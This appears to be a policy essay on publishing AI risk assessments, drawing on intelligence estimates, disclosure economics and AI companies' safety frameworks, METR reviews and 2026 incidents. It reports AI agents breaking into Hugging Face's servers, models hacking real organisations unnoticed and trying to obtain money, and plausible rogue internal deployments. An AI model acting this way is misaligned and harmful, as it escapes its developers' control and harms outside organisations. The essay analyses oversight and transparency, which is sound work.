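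The best direct testimony is *Fingar*, an interview with Greg Bruno. Fingar said that if the Council had expected the Iran key judgments to come out, "the judgments would be the same", but he would have framed them differently, reminding readers at the start that a bomb needs fissile material, which Iran was still working to produce. He was defending his own work, which gave him a reason to say that his judgments would not have changed. But he also wanted future estimates to stay secret, and saying that publicity corrupts judgment would have helped his case. Hadley thought the authors would have written the text "very differently", though he too meant a public version of the same findings.

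The public Iraq white paper was bolder than the secret version, which is the opposite of what McConnell feared. It is poor evidence about candour, however, because the analysts had already reached their judgments when officials edited them for release. The climate estimate fits his fear a little better. Schoonover thought it lacked a strong opening statement, as we would expect if publicity made analysts timid. But a text that many agencies negotiate line by line may come out bland whether or not anyone plans to publish it.

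These cases give good evidence that analysts present a judgment differently when they expect it to be published, but very little evidence that they change the judgment itself. They cannot rule out that second effect, because a doubt that an analyst never wrote down would not appear in either version. An AI testing laboratory could learn more by telling a randomly chosen half of its reviewers that their comments will be published, then counting how many objections each half raises.

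Dissenters in an AI laboratory may also need more protection than dissenters in an NIE. The dissent about the aluminium tubes came from the Energy Department, a large institution. If Heron's laboratory reports that two of its nine testers disagree, their colleagues will know who they are, and a determined journalist could find out. The laboratory could publish the objection and the dissenters' type of expertise without naming them.

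### What AI assessments can borrow

The published key judgments on Iran were accurate but caused trouble, mainly because they were not written for the public. The remedy is to plan the public version from the start. When officials leaked fragments in 2006, the remedy was to release more and have an opponent who had read everything confirm that the release was fair. In 2002, officials in both countries wrote new texts for a public argument and presented them as the work of their intelligence services. Publishing more such texts would only have spread the error. The remedy in that case is to keep the assessment separate from the case for a policy and check that the public version matches the original.

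Heron's developer could repeat the white paper's mistakes without publishing a false number. Suppose its testers write: "We judge with moderate confidence that Heron gives a beginner little help towards a biological weapon. Two of nine testers consider this too confident, because volunteers in the trial gave up early." The communications staff shorten this to "Heron gives a beginner little help towards a biological weapon." If a lawyer asks them to mention the dissent, they might write "most testers agree", which is still misleading if the two dissenters are the only ones who have run such a trial before.

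A public summary should therefore include the confidence levels and dissents of the full text, and indicate the dissenters' expertise. It should also state near the top what the testers did not examine, so that nobody mistakes a finding about known pathogens for one about all pathogens. Hadley suggested that intelligence estimates also include a pie chart, with each slice sized by how much a question matters and marked to show how much the agencies know about it. In an AI assessment, this would keep readers from overlooking a short, uncertain chapter on whether the model might escape control when the chapter on hacking is long and confident.

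Before the developer publishes the summary, somebody independent should compare it with the full text. The Senate committee published its comparison 21 months after Congress voted on the war, and in that time an AI company would probably have replaced the model. The comparison need not be long or reveal anything dangerous. Harman's was one sentence, and external reviewers have begun to do similar work on AI companies' redacted reports. The reviewer should look hardest for errors that suit the publisher. Two governments that wanted support for action against Iraq published texts that were too alarming, but a company that wants to sell a model is more likely to publish a text that is too reassuring.

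The comparison with intelligence is weakest for open-weight models, because outsiders can repeat the tests, while readers in 2002 could not gather their own intelligence in Iraq. It is stronger for closed models, and strongest for whether a future model would resist its developer's control. That question resembles the one the agencies were least sure about, which was what Saddam Hussein would do if he were desperate. Readers have to rely on experts' judgment for both questions, so they need to know how confident the experts are.

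## Whether publication holds AI companies to their word

Once a company has published a safety framework or a risk report, outsiders can compare its actions with its promises. This restrains the company only if it loses something when it is caught breaking a promise. A company can avoid being caught by publishing only what suits it, or by wording its promises so loosely that nobody can tell when it has broken one.

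### Why a silent company should look bad

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that companies will publish even unflattering evidence without a law requiring it. Suppose every AI company has measured the risk from its model on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most dangerous, and the scores are spread evenly across the scale. Customers know that each company has a score, and they mark a company down by one point for each point of risk they expect. A company can keep its score secret but cannot lie about it.

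Suppose AI companies' risk scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with 100 the most dangerous. If every company kept quiet, customers would assume each one scored the average, 50. A company that scored 30 would then gain by publishing, as would every other company below 50. Once those companies have published, customers know that the silent ones average 75, so the companies between 50 and 75 publish too. The remaining silent companies now average 87.5, and this continues until only the most dangerous company has nothing to gain by publishing.

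In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of publishing. For an AI company this could include staff time, help to rivals and lawsuits that quote the report. Call the cost *c*, and let *t* be the score at which a company does equally well by publishing or keeping quiet. The silent companies score between *t* and 100, so customers assume (*t* + 100)/2 about each of them. A company that publishes a score of *t* ends up as badly off as if customers had marked it down by *t* + *c*. The two are equal when

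*t* + *c* = (*t* + 100)/2, which gives *t* = 100 − 2*c*.

| Cost of publishing | Companies that publish | Risk that customers assume for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All but the worst | 100 |
| 10 | Those below 80 | 90 |
| 25 | Those below 50 | 75 |
| 40 | Those below 20 | 60 |
| 50 or more | None | 50 |

Each extra point of publishing burden lowers the cutoff by two points, because a company that stops publishing is safer than those already silent, so it improves their average and makes silence more attractive to the next company. A penalty for silence has the opposite effect. If the publishing burden were 40 points, a 10-point legal penalty for silence would lead companies scoring below 40 to publish, instead of only those below 20.

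Real customers are less suspicious of missing information than the theory requires. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in 1994, makers of low-fat salad dressings labelled them voluntarily, but most makers of fattier ones did not. The economist Alan Mathios found that the fattiest dressings lost sales once they had to carry labels, so shoppers had not fully inferred from the missing labels how fatty they were. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found the same mistake in a laboratory game, where players guessed too favourably about numbers that other players had chosen to hide.

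Customers also have to care about the risk. Shoppers eat the salad dressing they buy, but most of the people Heron might harm, such as patients at a hospital that a gang attacks, never bought anything from its developer. The developer may therefore lose few sales by keeping quiet about the risk to those people.

### What companies promise and publish

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

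Most companies scored close to zero for promising to look for unidentified risks. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. If Heron's developer promises to keep the risk acceptable, no test result can show that it has broken its promise. Most companies also wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and few said clearly who would decide.

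Low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is measured against nuclear power. The scoring criteria came from an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, and a company scores points for writing a commitment down, whether or not it keeps it. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. A company that calls one of those commitments impractical has to explain why a competitor has already made it.

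Academic researchers compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers much more than safety, including training data and how people use the models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100 from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and the list of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle, and the researchers suspected that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one. Verrecchia's cost of disclosure may be part of the explanation, since IBM is not competing to build the most capable model and gives away less by describing its work.

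In 2025, several companies published system cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but there is little sign that customers left any of the three companies over late or missing cards. California has since passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a report when they release a model.

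### Promises rewritten after publication

Anthropic's scaling policy has the longest public history of any framework. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version since September 2023, and the company keeps a public log of the changes in each.

In that log, Anthropic (2026) lists several times it fell short of its first policy. For example, it finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The next version of the policy allowed six months between tests instead of three, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company first put safeguards at that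 level into use that same month.

The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0. Earlier versions consisted of if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain ability. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for dropping these commitments. First, the company often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, because models now pass most of the quick biological tests, while slower studies give ambiguous results and finish after more powerful models have come out. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The company now sets itself "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and publicly grades its own progress. It lists the stricter measures separately, as recommendations for the whole industry.

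The first reason is persuasive, since a promise that depends on a measurement means little if nobody can make the measurement. The third is harder to accept because the company had chosen the safeguards itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the promises Anthropic withdrew when making important decisions. For example, an engineer who joined the company because of those promises could not recover the years spent there.

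Publication did not stop Anthropic from rewriting its policy, but it let critics compare the old text with the new one, and the company had to explain the change. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies have also weakened commitments, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless companies log and justify their changes.

After the August 2026 report, thezvi wrote that he now expects any leading AI company to change a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed it if the model seems dangerous. On that view, readers can learn roughly how a company thinks from its framework, but they should not rely on the exact words. Treating thresholds this flexibly may well produce good decisions if the people making them have good judgment and little reason to deceive themselves, but people make advance commitments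 because they cannot count on either condition.

Under its current policy, Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect. Requiring companies to announce any weakening 60 days ahead would help, because employees and outsiders could object before a model that could be released only under the weaker rule was ready.

### The first complaint under SB 53

California's law lets the state enforce a company's published framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an advocacy group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its framework. OpenAI had just released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety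 research, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it is also capable of long-range autonomy, meaning it can work independently for long periods. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the report it published with the model. A lawyer at another advocacy group, Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

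A court that accepted OpenAI's reading of the document would still have to decide a scientific question, whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that it has no definitive way to measure this, and relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

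The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Two months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation. The complaint shows that publication can let outsiders challenge a company, because the Midas Project needed only the framework and the system card to make its case. It also shows that vague wording can protect a company, since OpenAI's defence depended on it.

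A company can also limit its legal exposure by keeping its voluntary promises separate from its legal commitments. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary and addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in a separate compliance document. Breaking a promise in the better-known scaling policy may therefore not break the law. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that a company that faced a fine for missing any goal it published would publish easier goals. But readers need to know which of a company's promises are enforceable.

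### How METR judged the redactions

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the report with and without redactions. Anthropic had asked METR to comment publicly on what kind of material the company had cut, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any cut affected a point where METR disagreed with the report.

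The cuts were small and covered technical details, such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR agreed that these details could help competitors and thought that publishing them would have done little for transparency or safety. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, which readers could not have checked for themselves.

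Two of the cuts mattered to METR's judgment: an estimate of how much more computing went into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought it right to withhold both, but asked Anthropic to summarize them. The final report mentions that METR received the information, so readers know what kind of evidence they are missing and who has seen it.

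The more serious problems in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 were in the arguments the company had left in. METR, which reviewed the report, agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. METR (2026) added that its confidence was partly based on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

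METR was more critical of Anthropic's first full risk report, from February 2026. Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research, relying partly on a survey of how employees used the model. METR found that the survey was too small and too crudely designed to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

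In both 2026 reviews, METR supported Anthropic's conclusion partly because of things nobody could have known when the company released the model, which matters when judging whether the company had good enough reasons at the time. Readers of the public report would have struggled to notice the miscounted answer without the survey responses, so in this case an outside reviewer added something that publication alone could not.

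The reviews also changed what Anthropic wrote. During the 2025 pilot, METR's significant objections fell from six to three and its minor ones from 17 to nine, partly because Anthropic revised the text. METR now publishes separate reviews of the original and revised versions, so that readers can see what the company first thought was good enough.

### A report on four companies

METR then tried to assess several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not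 have made it hard to shut down.

The companies could decide which of their private information went into the report and saw a draft a week before publication, but they could not veto the report. METR considers this better than its earlier arrangements, under which certain reports needed company approval.

But METR also let any company leave the project without anyone being told. Grossman and Milgrom argue that customers punish a silent company because they know it has something to publish. A company that left METR's project would have looked the same to the public as one METR had never invited. This removes the penalty for silence, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and left after seeing its results. METR may have had little choice, since some of the four might not have joined without the option to leave.

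METR acknowledged other compromises. It mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, so it removed some interesting supporting details without saying so. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor central to the assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so customers and legislators can't learn from the report which of the four is the most careful, and a careful company gets no credit for it. If the law guaranteed its access, METR could drop the silent exit and name each company's weaknesses.

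### An incident that Anthropic removed

In August 2026 Anthropic corrected its February report, because the gap in its biological filters already existed when it rated the risk "very low". According to The Next Web, the company wrote that the report had not considered the platforms its contractors used as a possible source of risk. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", and thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

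Anthropic also raised its current rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The company wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had become less certain of them.

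Anthropic disclosed unflattering mistakes, though no law obviously required it to publish so much. thezvi had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because, while he would have expected mistakes at least this bad, he would not have expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He added that this assumes the company was not leaving out the worst ones.

Anthropic openly redacted one incident in full. It had given a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. The model's review, which took 24 minutes and is printed in the report, describes the text as largely faithful but objects that the redacted incident was among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned. The review argues that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that Anthropic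 could have published an abstract version.

Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair but published the report with the incident redacted. Readers cannot judge that decision because they cannot tell whether the incident would reveal a weakness that a future model could exploit or only embarrass the company. A model's opinion of a report on models like itself is also weak evidence in either direction, a limitation stated in the review. An outside reviewer who had read the redacted passage could have told the public whether it affected the rating, but nobody asked for such a review of this part of the report.

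The review also discloses that the decision to raise the misalignment rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The Iraq white paper left out this kind of dissent. The disclosure would have been more useful if it had summarized what each side thought.

Anthropic attracts most of the criticism in this area because it publishes the most. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. Readers who compare companies by the number of faults they have admitted will rank the most candid one last. If enough customers or politicians do this, publishing will harm companies more and, according to the theory, more of them will keep quiet.

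### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report to the state, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law mostly limits required reports to incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the broader bill.

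That law therefore did not require OpenAI to publish its August report. The company may not have had much choice, because Hugging Face could have made the escape public. An escape that harmed nobody outside OpenAI would have been much easier to keep quiet.

METR and Redwood Research published their analysis on the same day as the company's account, so journalists and legislators could check one against the other before making up their minds. The Senate's comparison of the two Iraq texts came out long after Congress had voted. But a company expecting worse findings might not have invited outside investigators.

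According to thezvi, OpenAI's disclosure also led its competitor Anthropic to search the records of its own tests, where it found three incidents in which its models had hacked real organizations without the company noticing. The search covered 141,006 test runs. This is the best evidence in the record that publishing a failure makes other companies safer. Anthropic only had to learn that such a thing could happen, so the effect did not depend on a fine or on anyone's reputation.

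Members of Congress questioned Anthropic soon after it disclosed the three incidents. They wrote on August 10 that the company had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a second letter, they complained that it had still not fully answered whether these were the only incidents, whether anyone had warned it beforehand, and how one of its models had tried to obtain money (Office of Rep. Casar).

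Such letters are a burden on companies that publish, but they are also part of the scrutiny that publication is supposed to make possible. A company that had disclosed nothing would not have been asked about its logs.

Anthropic has since promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour between system cards, "with clear criteria for what we report and when" (Anthropic). If the criteria are public and specific, readers could learn something from the absence of a report. Suppose a company promises to report every time a model reaches the internet from a closed test. If a quarter passes without a report, either no model did so, the company did not notice, or it broke its promise. An employee who knows of an unreported case can point to the rule the company broke.

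### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Publication can also pressure a company to fix faults that others have found. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and testing organizations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 211 findings of a possible safety hazard in a particular company's models, and classed 179 of them as significant.

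For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), Casper and colleagues could find no specific and proportionate response that the company had made public and linked to the finding. They found some influence on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding action in only one case.

The true share of findings that led to a fix could be much higher than 14%, because the researchers counted a response only if the company had published it and credited the evaluation. If a government laboratory found the rewording that gets past Heron's filters, the developer might fix the filter the same day and say nothing, either to avoid drawing attention to the flaw or because its own staff already knew about it.

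But a tester who reports a weakness and hears nothing back has to run the test again to find out whether the company has repaired it, and may no longer have access to the model. Companies could fix this with little effort by listing outside findings in each system card and marking them as repaired, disputed or still open. The list could identify an unrepaired weakness by a reference number, without describing it. Food and aviation regulators have formal procedures for following up on what inspectors find, and Belfer Center researchers recommend something similar for AI.

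### Evidence that nobody produces

All the checks described so far start with something a company has written down or an outsider has measured. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, argue that companies also influence what evidence exists. Drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, they describe how firms have affected what research gets done, who sees the results, whether people trust them, and whether the firm ever acknowledges the risk. Redaction rules address only who sees the results.

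In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed why silence is weaker evidence of a bad result when a company may have no result to publish. In the earlier example, companies have risk scores from 0 to 100. If publishing is free but half of them have never run the test, customers cannot tell an untested company from one that is hiding a bad result, so they judge both by the average of the silent group. That average is about 59, because untested companies average 50 and those hiding bad results average 79. A company that scored above 59 therefore looks safer if it keeps quiet. Even if only one company in ten is untested, those that scored above 76 can hide their results.

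The record has several gaps of this kind, though none proves bad faith. OpenAI's special safeguards depend on a form of autonomy that it cannot yet measure well. The setting that switched off Anthropic's biological filters also switched off the logging, so for 11 months the company collected no ready evidence that anything was wrong. The August report has no separate rating for hacking, which thezvi found odd. Anthropic reasons that hacking alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale its policy covers. Whether or not that is right, the company chose which risks to rate, and an external reviewer who checks each rating against the evidence may not ask for a missing one.

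A rule that companies must publish all their results could make this worse. If Heron's developer must publish whatever a biology trial finds, it has a reason to skip the trial or run a small one that is unlikely to find much. SB 53 leaves the choice of tests largely to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends this as a way to gather evidence while the science is young, provided that the state can check what companies tell it. It also concludes that California needs stronger independent testing and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

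Ezell and Bucknall's remedies include requiring experiments, protecting whistleblowers and limiting confidentiality. In Dye's version of the theory, a company that must run a test can't excuse its silence by saying it never looked, and once customers know that every company has a result, they again treat silence as a bad sign. Choosing the test is difficult, because regulators who fix a list of experiments will tend to cover last year's dangers, and companies will prepare for exactly those. A regulator could instead require a small number of standard tests and let an outside evaluator choose one more each time, after seeing how the company uses its models. The developer could not then avoid the biology trial by declining to pay for it, or know in advance which weakness the evaluator would look for.
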